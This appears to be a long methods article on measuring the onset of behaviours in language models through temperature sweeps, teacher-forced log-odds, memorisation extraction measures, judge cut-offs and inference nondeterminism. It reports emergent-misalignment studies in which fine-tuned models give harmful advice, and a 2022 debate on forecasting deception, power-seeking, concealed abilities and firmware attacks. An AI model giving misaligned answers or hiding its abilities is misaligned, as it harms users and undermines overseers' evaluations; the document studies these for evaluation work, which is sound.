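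Real texts rarely have 20 equally difficult tokens. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage for which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 36 positions in a row, second at the next and first at all the rest. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at that one position and never returned to the passage. Sampling from the top 40 tokens would reproduce all 50 tokens in 16.2% of attempts. The curve for such a text would look much more like a single-token curve than like the curve in the table. A team should therefore find out which positions account for most of the missing probability before applying any formula for length.

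#### Answers with several parts

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive a similar delay for answers with several fields, all of which must be correct. Their control variable is the scale of the model, λ. Suppose that a model's confidence in one field falls short of certainty by a/λ^α, where a and α are constants. It then passes a threshold τ at

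λ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

Requiring an exact match over k fields multiplies this scale by k^(1/α). The chance of at least one error among k fields is at most k times the chance of an error in one, so ka replaces a. With four fields and α = 0.5, the model would need 16 times the scale. In the training example, errors shrink exponentially with the number of steps rather than as a power of scale, so doubling the length of an already long text adds only about 69 steps.

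Alpay and Alakkad also gave such tasks to a panel of language models. On a task with several fields, the exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system passed, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. The pattern matches the prediction, but one passing system is not enough to test the exponent.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole texts

For a single token with a fixed set of rivals, raising P to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the result for temperature T. For longer texts, this gives a different distribution from the one the decoder samples, so a team that stores only P can't use this method to get results for other temperatures.

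Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 40% and always uses the same words. Otherwise it helps, and it chooses among ten equally likely replies that all start with "Sure". The refusal has a probability of 40% and each helpful reply has 6%. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities of the two opening words and rescales them, which favours "Sure". Squaring the probabilities of the 11 complete texts favours the refusal, because it is by far the most probable single text:

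| | T = 1 | T = 0.5, applied to each token | T = 0.5, applied to whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% | 31% | 82% |
| All helpful replies | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Token-by-token temperature sampling and temperature scaling of whole texts move the refusal rate in opposite directions. *Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models* (Scheufele, Blohm and Garg, 2026) traces the mismatch to how each method rescales probabilities. Token-by-token sampling divides by a separate total at each position, which depends on the words already written, whereas whole-text scaling divides every text's rescaled probability by one shared total. Computing that shared total would mean summing over every possible text, which is feasible only for toy examples.

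They also measured how far ordinary token-level scaling changes the distribution over whole texts. Their "effective temperature" compares the probability ratios between pairs of texts before and after scaling. If whole texts followed the setting exactly, the effective temperature would equal it. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a setting of 0.8 gave an effective temperature of 0.94. Even with settings as extreme as 0.1 and 3, the effective temperature ranged only from about 0.15 to 1.10. The mismatch is mathematical, so it also applies to current models, though its size may differ from GPT-2's.

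The T in a temperature sweep is always the token-level temperature, since that is the setting decoding software uses. A team should therefore save the logits at every position, or at least choose its temperatures before discarding them, because the text's total log-probability at T = 1 is not enough to calculate its probability at other temperatures.

### Measuring memorisation this way

Research on memorisation routinely uses teacher-forced probability because the target text is known exactly. The usual test prompts a model with the start of a passage from its training data, decodes greedily and checks whether the output matches the rest. Hayes and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with the probability of the correct continuation. They used 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, and sampled from the top 40 tokens at T = 1.

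Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With enough sampling attempts, 9.04% and 16.07% would appear. Greedy decoding also ranked two models differently from sampling. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate for any given number of attempts and required chance of success. The same reversal can presumably happen between two checkpoints.

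The 9.04% is partly due to truncation. About nine in ten of the targets had a probability of exactly zero because at least one of their tokens ranked below 40th. Without truncation, every target would have a probability above zero, so 100% would appear "eventually" and the measure would be meaningless without a limit on attempts.

A model can also give a text a low probability without having memorised it, so Hayes and colleagues scored emails from a different collection, which they treated as unseen. Almost none of these emails had a 10% chance of being reproduced in fewer than 50,000 attempts. A study of onset curves could add a similar control by scoring a text of similar length and style that the training should not have affected. If its probability rises as much as the target's, the model has probably just become better at that kind of writing.

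Computing teacher-forced probability in a single forward pass depends on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from a masked text and fill in the tokens in varying orders. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the measure to these models by multiplying together each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in. Scheufele and colleagues found that estimates for one text vary widely between orders, so a team has to average over many orders or accept a noisy estimate.

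### One wording out of many

A behaviour can usually be worded in many ways, and the teacher-forced probability of one text covers only that wording. Even a copied passage can vary slightly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, and two near copies had 14.8% and 6.7%. The combined probability of all the versions they found within five token edits of the original was at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

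Summing over every variant is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling is possible but slow, as a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them. They then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the target. This sum is a guaranteed lower bound and takes about as much computation as 20 samples. In one test case, it was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

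On Wikipedia articles, this raised the share of passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B (those it could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%) from 1.42% for exact copies to 2.57%. The mix of wordings also changed with model size. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the exact text made up a median of 28% of the total probability for extractable *Gatsby* passages, and this share fell substantially in larger models. For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, the share rose slightly with model size. An onset curve for one exact wording could likewise rise or fall because probability moves between wordings, even if the behaviour rate stays the same.

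Beam search works well here because a memorised text is highly predictable at almost every position. A 50-token text with a probability of 0.1% can depart from the model's first choice at nine positions at most. Harmful advice can be worded in many more ways, so 20 partial texts would probably cover a tiny part of it.

#### Scoring several texts or the deciding tokens

For behaviours with a modest number of forms, a team can write out a set of wordings and add their probabilities. No wording in the set should be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some outputs twice. For example, the probability of "Sorry" already includes the probability of "Sorry, but". The sum is a lower bound on the behaviour's rate if every output that begins with one of the wordings shows the behaviour.

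If the first few words largely settle the outcome, it's simpler to score only those. The deciding token may not come first, though. A reply that starts with "I" can continue with "can" or "can't", so the team supplies "I" and reads the probabilities at the next position. The team should also sample some full outputs at several checkpoints, because the link between opening and behaviour can change during training. For example, a model might learn to apologise and then comply anyway.

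A third option is to sample outputs from the model at a late checkpoint, keep those that show the behaviour and score them at an earlier checkpoint. Each text's weight is its early probability divided by its late probability. If 60 of 100 late outputs show the behaviour and each of those 60 was a thousand times less probable at the early checkpoint, the estimated early rate is 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.06%. With long texts these weights vary enormously, and a few texts can dominate the estimate. The estimate can also miss forms of the behaviour that only the early model produced.

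### Why a preference score is not a rate

Long texts have such small probabilities that researchers often divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens. This makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability of any output. With an average of −0.1 per token, a 20-token text has a probability of 13.5% and a 200-token text has a probability of two in a billion.

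Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used both a length-normalised preference score and ordinary sampling. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Each of 69 prompts had one aligned and one misaligned response, and the preference score was the misaligned response's average log-probability per token minus the aligned response's. They also sampled free responses at T = 1 without truncation and had another model judge them for alignment and coherence.

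Fine-tuning raised both the preference score and the rate of misaligned answers. On 50 of the prompts, the preference score rose by an average of 0.45 for the medical model, 0.47 for the financial model and 0.41 for the sports model. On a separate set of 168 prompts, these models gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of samples, respectively. The size of the shift in preference score is hard to interpret by itself. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a shift of 0.45 per token would multiply the relative probability of the misaligned one by more than 10^19, yet about three quarters of the medical model's sampled answers did not count as misaligned.

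Haseeb and Tahir warn that the preference score does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned answers, and their own results bear this out. They applied both measures to the same nine prompts:

| Fine-tuned model | Average preference for the misaligned response | Misaligned answers when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

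The medical and sports models slightly preferred the aligned responses on average, but about two in five of their sampled answers were misaligned. The sports model had the lower preference score but the higher misalignment rate. Nine prompts are too few to draw conclusions from that reversal, but they do show that the misalignment rate can be high even when the preference score is near zero.

Which model wrote the responses may also matter. The medical model wrote all of them, including those used to score the financial and sports models, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. If the model under test would never write a supplied text because of its style, length or subject, it assigns that text a tiny probability, even if its own responses often show the behaviour. If that probability rises, the model may have moved towards the behaviour or just towards the style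 of the text.

A preference score compares two responses to the same prompt, which removes some of the effect of style, and it is well suited to studying a model's internals. Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of particular attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, from one model into another and measured the effect on identical text, whereas free generation would have produced different texts under each condition. However, a team needs the behaviour rate itself to determine when a behaviour begins, and a preference score can only suggest which checkpoints to sample more heavily.

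### When the answer follows reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The final answer may be a single word, but its probability depends on the reasoning that came before it. The behaviour rate is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

rate = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

Here r is one possible chain of reasoning. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 98% after half the chains and 2% after the other half. The overall rate is 50%, but a researcher who scored the answer after one fixed chain would report 98% or 2%. Scoring the answer without any reasoning gives its probability when the model responds at once, which may differ from all of these figures.

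The practical remedy is to sample perhaps 50 reasoning chains per prompt, append the answer to each, and average the model's probability for it. This is less noisy than counting sampled answers if the reasoning leaves the outcome open. If the harmful answer has a 50% probability after every chain, one chain is enough to find the rate, whereas counting would take hundreds of outputs. In the example with 98% and 2%, the reasoning has almost settled the answer, so scoring it saves few samples.

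When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects both the reasoning and the answer. Reasoning chains sampled at T = 1 don't represent those the model would write at T = 0.5, so rescaling the answer's logits captures only part of the effect. A full sweep therefore requires new chains at each temperature. It also requires new chains at each checkpoint, because reusing chains from one checkpoint would hide any change in the reasoning.

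### Can rising log-likelihood warn of a jump?

Teacher-forced probability might serve as a warning if it rises long before a behaviour shows up in samples. AI safety researchers debated this idea online in 2022. The argument for it relied on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On seven of its tasks, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, while the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of its teacher-forced probability) had been rising smoothly. The idea's proponent suggested tracking the log-likelihood of dangerous behaviours, such as deception or seeking power, in the same way. The proponent soon narrowed the claim, saying that the trend could indicate whether a behaviour would appear, but not when.

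Critics objected that nobody had identified the point on the smooth curve at which accuracy would jump. They also asked whether log-likelihood rises just as smoothly on tasks where accuracy stayed flat. If it does, it can't be used to predict whether accuracy will jump. One reply was that the timing depends on measurable things, such as output length, the definition of success and the spread of the logits, and that someone could test this by using small models to predict large models' results before seeing those results.

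The 20-token example supports part of that reply. At step 600, the text's log-probability is −14 and the midpoint at T = 1 is 334 steps away. A single token with a probability of one in a million also has a log-probability of −14, but at the same pace it would need almost 1,400 steps to reach 50%. A forecast from the total alone could therefore be off by a factor of four. The log-probabilities at individual positions would correct this, though the forecast would still assume that the logits keep rising at the same pace.

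Another objection was that larger models become more coherent in general, which raises the probability of any sensible text, harmful or not. In the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions rose together and separated only once training used slightly more than 10^22 arithmetic operations. The gap between the log-probabilities of a harmful and a harmless response is therefore a better warning sign than the log-probability of the harmful response alone.

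The hardest problem is finding a text to score. A refusal has a few common openings, and a memorised passage has one correct version. One participant asked what the equivalent would be for a model that conceals its abilities or breaks into the firmware of a graphics chip. Such behaviour could take thousands of tokens, depend on how other software responds and have no standard wording. Supporters of the idea suggested asking models direct questions about what they would do, since short answers are easy to score. But a model's answers about itself may differ from what it does when the opportunity arises. A flat curve would also offer little reassurance, because the question may have failed to bring out the behaviour.

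## How is a temperature sweep designed and read?

A full sweep records onset curves sampled at several temperatures and the teacher-forced log-odds of the behaviour at every checkpoint, all from the same training run. The curves show how steeply the behaviour rate rises under each decoding rule, and the log-odds show whether the model itself changed by an unusual amount during that rise.

The protocol below is for a team that has seen a jump, still has its checkpoints and can run them on its own machines. There appears to be no published standard, so the numerical settings are suggestions.

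### The protocol

1. Define the behaviour and its scorer. Write down what counts as an instance, how to treat refusals and incoherent outputs, and which model or program does the scoring. Keep the scorer's own settings fixed throughout, including its temperature.

2. Fix the prompts, the system text (the standing instructions placed before each prompt) and the maximum output length. A short limit can lower the rate by cutting off behaviours that appear late in an output.

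3. Choose the checkpoints. Spread some evenly over the whole run and add extra ones around the jump. The distant ones matter because the curve at T = 1 can start to rise hundreds of steps before the greedy curve does. A team with too few checkpoints can resume training from the last one before the jump and save more often, provided that it also kept the optimiser's state (the running averages used by the training algorithm) and the order of the data.

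4. Turn truncation off. Set top-p to 1 and min-p to 0, disable top-k, and remove any penalty on repeated words, since that changes the logits too. Enter these values explicitly, because blank settings may pick up defaults. To check the result, find a prompt on which the behaviour's first token has a probability of about 1%, draw 1,000 outputs at T = 1 and see whether roughly 10 begin with that token.

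5. Write down the decision rule before drawing the samples for the sweep.

6. Measure the behaviour rate at T = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with T = 0 meaning greedy decoding. Go above 1 only while the outputs stay coherent. One possible limit is the temperature at which the coherent share falls 5 percentage points below its level at T = 1. The number of outputs to draw depends on how rare the behaviour is.

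7. Compute the teacher-forced log-odds for each prompt at each checkpoint. If one token decides the outcome, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that lead to the behaviour and convert the sum to log-odds. For longer behaviours, score the deciding position or a set of wordings. Keep the value for every prompt as well as the average.

8. Find the onset point, midpoint and width at each temperature, either by fitting a curve or by interpolating between checkpoints. If the rate goes from below 10% to above 90% between two neighbouring checkpoints, report only that the width is less than the distance between them. A straight line from 0% at step 400 to 100% at step 450 would give a width of 40 steps, but that number comes from the line and not from any measurement. If a curve never reaches 50% or 90%, report the rates before and after the rise.

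9. Resample the prompts to get confidence intervals. With 200 prompts, draw 200 at random with repeats allowed, keep all their outputs at every checkpoint and temperature, and recalculate the widths and midpoints. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Using the same draw of prompts for every temperature also gives an interval for the ratio of two widths, which the decision rule needs.

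### Choosing the decision rule

The rule has to include separate tests for whether the log-odds jumped and whether decoding made the curve steeper. Both can be true, because greedy decoding can exaggerate a real jump.

The team whose greedy curve went from 0% at step 400 to 100% at step 450 could divide each prompt's rise in log-odds between those two checkpoints by the typical rise between other neighbouring checkpoints. A median ratio above 5 would count as a jump if the rise was at least 1 logit. A median ratio below 2 would count as no jump, and anything else would leave the question open. The team could then conclude that decoding had made the curve steeper if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the greedy width to the width at T = 1 was below one half.

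Other cut-offs would be just as defensible. Writing them down first matters because a sweep yields five curves with three fitted quantities each, and someone who looks through all of them afterwards can usually find a pattern that fits a favoured explanation. A rule stated in advance can also fail visibly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) trained small models to make their greedy outputs more repeatable, and registered a rule for predicting which models the method would work on. The rule was right for six models and wrong for the seventh, and the paper reported it as refuted.

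### What the team would see

If the team's model really did change gradually, as in the opening example, the sweep should give these expected rates:

| Temperature | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 450 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 31% | 77% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 43% | 60% | 92% |
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 57% | 86% |

Now suppose instead that the log-odds stayed at −6 through step 400 and were +6 from step 450 onwards. After rounding, every row would be 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%. The greedy row is the same in both cases, but at T = 1 the rate at step 400 is 45% in the gradual case and 0.25% in this one.

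A single extra temperature would therefore settle this example. The intermediate temperatures test the simple account, in which one token decides the behaviour. At step 400, the log-odds of the four sampled rates are about −0.8, −0.4, −0.27 and −0.2. Multiplying each by its temperature gives −0.2, the model's actual log-odds. If the four products had differed by more than sampling noise, the team would have had to look for several rival tokens, a behaviour many tokens long, or differences between prompts.

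### From patterns to readings

The readings in this table follow from the softmax formula and from the effects of prompt spread, length and truncation worked out earlier.

| Sampled curves | Teacher-forced log-odds | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise at the same step at every temperature | Jump at that step on most prompts | The model changed between those two checkpoints |
| Width shrinks in proportion to T, midpoint stays put | Smooth, and similar across prompts | Decoding made the cliff |
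| Width shrinks with T, midpoint moves | Smooth | Decoding made the cliff, and either the behaviour and its alternatives have unequal numbers of wordings or the behaviour takes many tokens |
| Curves nearly coincide | Smooth on each prompt, but far apart between prompts | Prompt spread sets the width, and there was no jump |
| Curves nearly coincide | Jump on each prompt, at different steps | The model changed suddenly many times, on a few prompts at a time |
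| Rise at the same step at every temperature | Smooth | The scorer has a cut-off that many outputs crossed together |
| Leap from exactly zero | Smooth | Truncation is still on |
| Rate falls above T = 1, along with the share of coherent outputs | Any | Nonsense is replacing the behaviour |

With two candidate tokens, changing the temperature moves the curve's onset and width but not its midpoint, so an unchanged midpoint is not evidence against a cliff created by decoding. A team that compared only midpoints would find the same value at every temperature and might conclude that the jump was in the model itself.

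Curves that nearly coincide are the easiest to misread, especially when checkpoints are far apart. In the earlier example with a prompt spread of 4 logits, the greedy curve and the curve at T = 1 are both a little over 1,000 steps wide. If the team had saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, both curves would rise mostly between the same few checkpoints, much as they would after a real jump. The log-odds of individual prompts would still rise steadily throughout.

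Average log-odds can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. If the log-odds for each of 200 prompts jumped by 12 logits at a different point in training, the average would rise smoothly. Plotting perhaps 20 prompts separately is a quick way to check for such jumps.

If the midpoint moves later at higher temperatures, this suggests that the alternatives have more wordings than the behaviour or that the output is long. If it moves earlier, this suggests that the behaviour has more wordings. A group of stubborn prompts can also move the midpoint, so the team should check the per-prompt values before it counts wordings.

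A real jump may not appear in the greedy curve, because the log-odds can jump and still stay below zero. The jump still indicates that the model changed, even without a greedy cliff.

### Scorers with cut-offs

The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the scorer. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark to measure emergent misalignment. Two judge models grade each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for the behaviour in question, where a lower behaviour grade means worse conduct. An answer counts as coherent if its coherence grade is above 50 and as misaligned if its behaviour grade is below 30. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned.

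The rate therefore depends on both cut-offs. Raising the coherence cut-off removes answers from the calculation, and raising the misalignment cut-off counts more of the remaining ones as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results for 15 combinations, with coherence cut-offs from 30 to 70 and misalignment cut-offs from 10 to 50. The order of their eight models hardly changed. The lowest rank correlation with the standard setting was 0.976, which corresponds to one swap between neighbours. For seven of the models, the standard deviation of the overall shift towards misalignment across combinations was 3% to 12% of the mean shift. The eighth model had hardly shifted towards misalignment.

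This is reassuring for comparisons between finished models, but it doesn't cover onset curves, because no intermediate checkpoints were graded. A cut-off could still matter there. In an invented example, the typical behaviour grade starts at 100 and falls by 1 point every 10 steps, and individual grades scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. With a cut-off of 30, the misalignment rate reaches 50% at step 700, and the rise has a width of only 77 steps. With a cut-off of 50, the same rise happens at step 500.

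Besides plotting the average grade, the team can recalculate the rate at two or three other cut-offs without new outputs from the model under test. If changing the cut-off moves the midpoint by hundreds of steps, much of the cliff's position depends on the scorer.

EMERGE also gets finer grades by having the judge answer with a single token and averaging all possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If the judge gives 20 and 40 equal probability, the answer scores 30, whereas a single sampled grade would be either 20 or 40. Adding a second judge helps only to a limited extent. EMERGE's judges agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well with a human annotator (0.59 and 0.60), so they probably share some errors.

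The teacher-forced measurement can also reintroduce a cut-off. The released benchmark includes modes that compare the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned response without generating text. One of them supplies a partial answer that stops just before the two responses diverge and compares the next token, which is close to what a sweep needs. But these modes count a prompt as misaligned whenever the misaligned option is more probable. Greedy decoding between two candidates applies the same threshold, so a curve of this count would have the same artificial cliff. A team that uses such prompts should keep the difference in log-probability.

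The choice of questions can hide a behaviour at every temperature. EMERGE reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave discriminatory answers more often than before. Their average misalignment rate was still 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, so a sweep with those questions would have produced flat lines.

### Incoherent outputs

The share of incoherent outputs usually grows with temperature, and fine-tuning can also increase it. In EMERGE, the coherent share of Qwen3-8B's outputs fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. If incoherent answers are excluded, the behaviour rate is calculated from fewer answers, and those that remain may be unusual.

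Suppose 95 of 100 outputs are coherent at T = 0.5, and 19 of those show the behaviour. At T = 1, 60 of 100 are coherent, and 15 of those show it. The rate among coherent outputs rises from 20% to 25%, while the rate among all outputs falls from 19% to 15%. If the team reports both rates and the coherent share at each temperature, readers can see that the two curves differ because of incoherent text. The team can also repeat the analysis using only the prompts that gave coherent outputs at every temperature. Domingues and colleagues did something similar when they compared models before and after fine-tuning. They restricted the comparison to questions scored for both, and the results hardly changed.

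Validity should be treated the same way when a task has a required format. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems under greedy decoding and at T = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, without top-k or top-p, and instructed them to output only the final number. OLMoE-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, almost never complied. Lenient scoring, which used the first whole number in each output, gave it 5.8% correct under greedy decoding and 3.8% at T = 1. Strict scoring would have given about zero at every temperature, hiding the decline.

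### Training seeds and control runs

Confidence intervals from resampled prompts don't include variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed trains on the data in a different order, and its curve may jump at a different point. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset once, and they note that their intervals don't capture this variation. Three to five training seeds would give a rough idea of it.

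The team should fit each run separately before averaging. If five runs jump from 0% to 100% at steps 500, 550, 600, 650 and 700, their average climbs in stages of 20 points over 200 steps. This happens at every temperature, so it looks like prompt spread. If every run jumps at the same step despite different data orders, the training schedule is a more likely cause than any particular batch of examples.

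Each run also needs at least two checkpoints before the jump and two after it. With only one on each side, a single faulty checkpoint could create the whole effect, and the team would have no ordinary intervals to compare the rise in log-odds against.

A control run shows whether the behaviour comes from the content of the training data or from fine-tuning itself. Each of EMERGE's thirteen harmful datasets has a harmless counterpart, and twelve of these use the same prompts with aligned answers. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate, the harmful versions moved models by 0.233 on average and the harmless versions by −0.023. The clear exception was Ministral 3 14B, which moved by 0.275 after training on secure code, the one counterpart with different prompts. Part of its change after training on insecure code may therefore have come from training on code in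 general. Running the same temperature sweep on the control run's checkpoints would reveal such a case.

### Near-ties in greedy decoding

On ordinary software, greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, though it should give the same one every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

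The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends partly on batch size, the number of requests processed together, which changes with the load on a shared server. The logits then shift by tiny amounts, which changes a greedy output only when the top two tokens are almost tied.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the tie has to be. They ran a small Qwen model on identical text, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, the top token changed at 62 positions, and at all of them the gap between the top two tokens had been below 0.05 logits. In a separate run on one type of chip, the top token changed at 45 positions in float16 and 320 in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit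 format widely used to run models. It never changed in float32, which takes about twice the memory and computation.

In a sweep, these disturbances mostly affect the greedy curve near its jump. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the disturbances to the gap were no larger than 0.375 logits. If the log-odds rise by 0.01 per step, a prompt stays within that distance of a tie for about 75 steps, so a greedy jump could appear one 50-step checkpoint early or late. The sampled curves are less sensitive, because a typical bfloat16 disturbance of 0.08 logits moves a probability only from 50% to 52% at T = 1 and to 58% at T = 0.25. Over many prompts, these errors should largely cancel.

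Long greedy outputs are more easily affected, since one changed token can alter all the text after it. In tests on school-level maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between a batch size of 1 and a batch size of 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's training method, which widens the gap between the top two tokens, reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. It would be a poor choice for a sweep anyway, because it changes the model being tested.

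The simplest precaution is to use the same hardware, number format and batch size for every checkpoint. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy results across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and recommends float32 for greedy decoding. Another option is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 of its completions were identical, but in a separate speed test 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a program for running models, has a similar mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this mode slows generation by 34% on average and accepts a random seed for each request, so sampled outputs are repeatable too.

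A team can test its own set-up by running the same prompts twice at one batch size and once at another. The two identical runs should match exactly, and any differences in the third come from batching. The test has to use prompts and outputs of realistic length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on their model with 512-token sequences, but with 384-token sequences and a batch size of 8 it changed the gap at more than half of positions. Testing only the longer sequences would have missed the problem.

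### A well-reported sweep of one checkpoint

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to report a temperature sweep. They studied how well language models turn arithmetic expressions into word problems that the same model or another can turn back into the original expression. To check that greedy decoding hadn't distorted their results, they ran Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five random seeds at each.

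They reported the share of valid word problems (those that passed a filter against mathematical notation) separately from accuracy:

| | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions recovered correctly | 35.7% | 30.7% | 13.9% |
| Word problems that passed the filter | 89.6% | not stated | 70.5% |

If invalid word problems count as failures, as they do in the main experiment, the two figures imply that accuracy among the valid ones fell from about 40% to about 20%. Most of the decline therefore occurred among valid problems rather than coming from invalid text.

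Suau and colleagues also split the results by difficulty. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% on those with two levels. The variation at two levels may be mostly noise, since only 15 of the 2,450 expressions have two levels. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across sampling seeds stayed below 1.5 percentage points, but it doesn't reflect variation from the choice of expressions or between training runs.

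The sweep is limited as a test for cliffs because it used one finished model, with no measurements across training. It therefore has no onset point, midpoint or width, and the probability of a correct answer under teacher forcing was not recorded. The same model recovers 35.7% of expressions under greedy decoding and 13.9% at T = 1, so an onset curve for this skill would probably reach any given accuracy later in training at T = 1 than under greedy decoding, as expected for an output that needs many correct tokens in a row.

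Suau and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding was the right choice for their main experiments because it gave the highest accuracy and no variation between seeds. That makes sense for ranking models at their best. But scoring highest is no reason to prefer a temperature when dating the onset of a behaviour, and researchers have to compare temperatures again at every checkpoint. The study's design of eleven temperatures and five seeds takes 55 runs for one checkpoint and would take 660 for 12.

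## What does a sweep cost, and which models permit one?

The compute a sweep needs depends on the number of checkpoints, the number of temperatures and the number of outputs behind each measured rate. The number of outputs per rate depends on the precision the team wants. If n outputs are independent and the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is √(p(1 − p) / n). Measuring a rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point therefore takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 outputs. Twenty checkpoints at five temperatures then need 47,500 outputs, or about 14 million tokens at 300 tokens each.

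Commercial prices give a rough idea of the cost, although neither model priced here permits a sweep. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. With prompts of 100 tokens, the 47,500 outputs would cost about $760 with Astra and $380 with Opus 5. Having Opus 5 grade them would add about $140 if it read 600 tokens per output and replied with only a number. If each answer followed 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the output tokens alone would cost about $5,500 at Astra's price. Using three training seeds, each with a control run, would multiply any of these figures by six.

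A team that runs the model itself pays for computing time instead. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the ordinary speed was 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. At that rate, the 47,500 outputs would take about 21 minutes, though longer outputs or a larger model could extend this to hours. The team also has to store the checkpoints, and twenty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 320 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

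### What a given number of samples can show

Measuring rare behaviours takes far more outputs. A standard error of one percentage point is a fifth of a 5% rate but as large as a 1% rate. Keeping the error at a fifth of the rate takes 2,475 outputs at 1% and about 25,000 at 0.1%.

If a team sees no instances in 100 outputs, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. For n outputs without an instance, the limit is about 3/n, so 475 outputs put it at about 0.6%. The standard error formula gives an error of zero when the measured rate is zero, so error bars based on it would make the flat part of an onset curve look perfectly measured, when it is the part the team knows least about. Sampling until a set number of instances appears avoids this problem, but the number of outputs needed is unpredictable.

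All these figures assume independent outputs. Suppose a team draws 10 outputs for each of 50 prompts and the behaviour rate is 5%. If every prompt has a 5% chance of producing the behaviour, the 500 outputs are effectively independent and the standard error is about 1 point. If instead 5% of prompts in general always produce the behaviour and the rest never do, all 10 outputs for a prompt will match in whether they show it. The team then has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is 3.1 points.

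Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. With n prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the outputs to each prompt. In Miller's example, each prompt's probability of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so with one output per prompt, a third of the variance comes from differences between prompts. Two outputs per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

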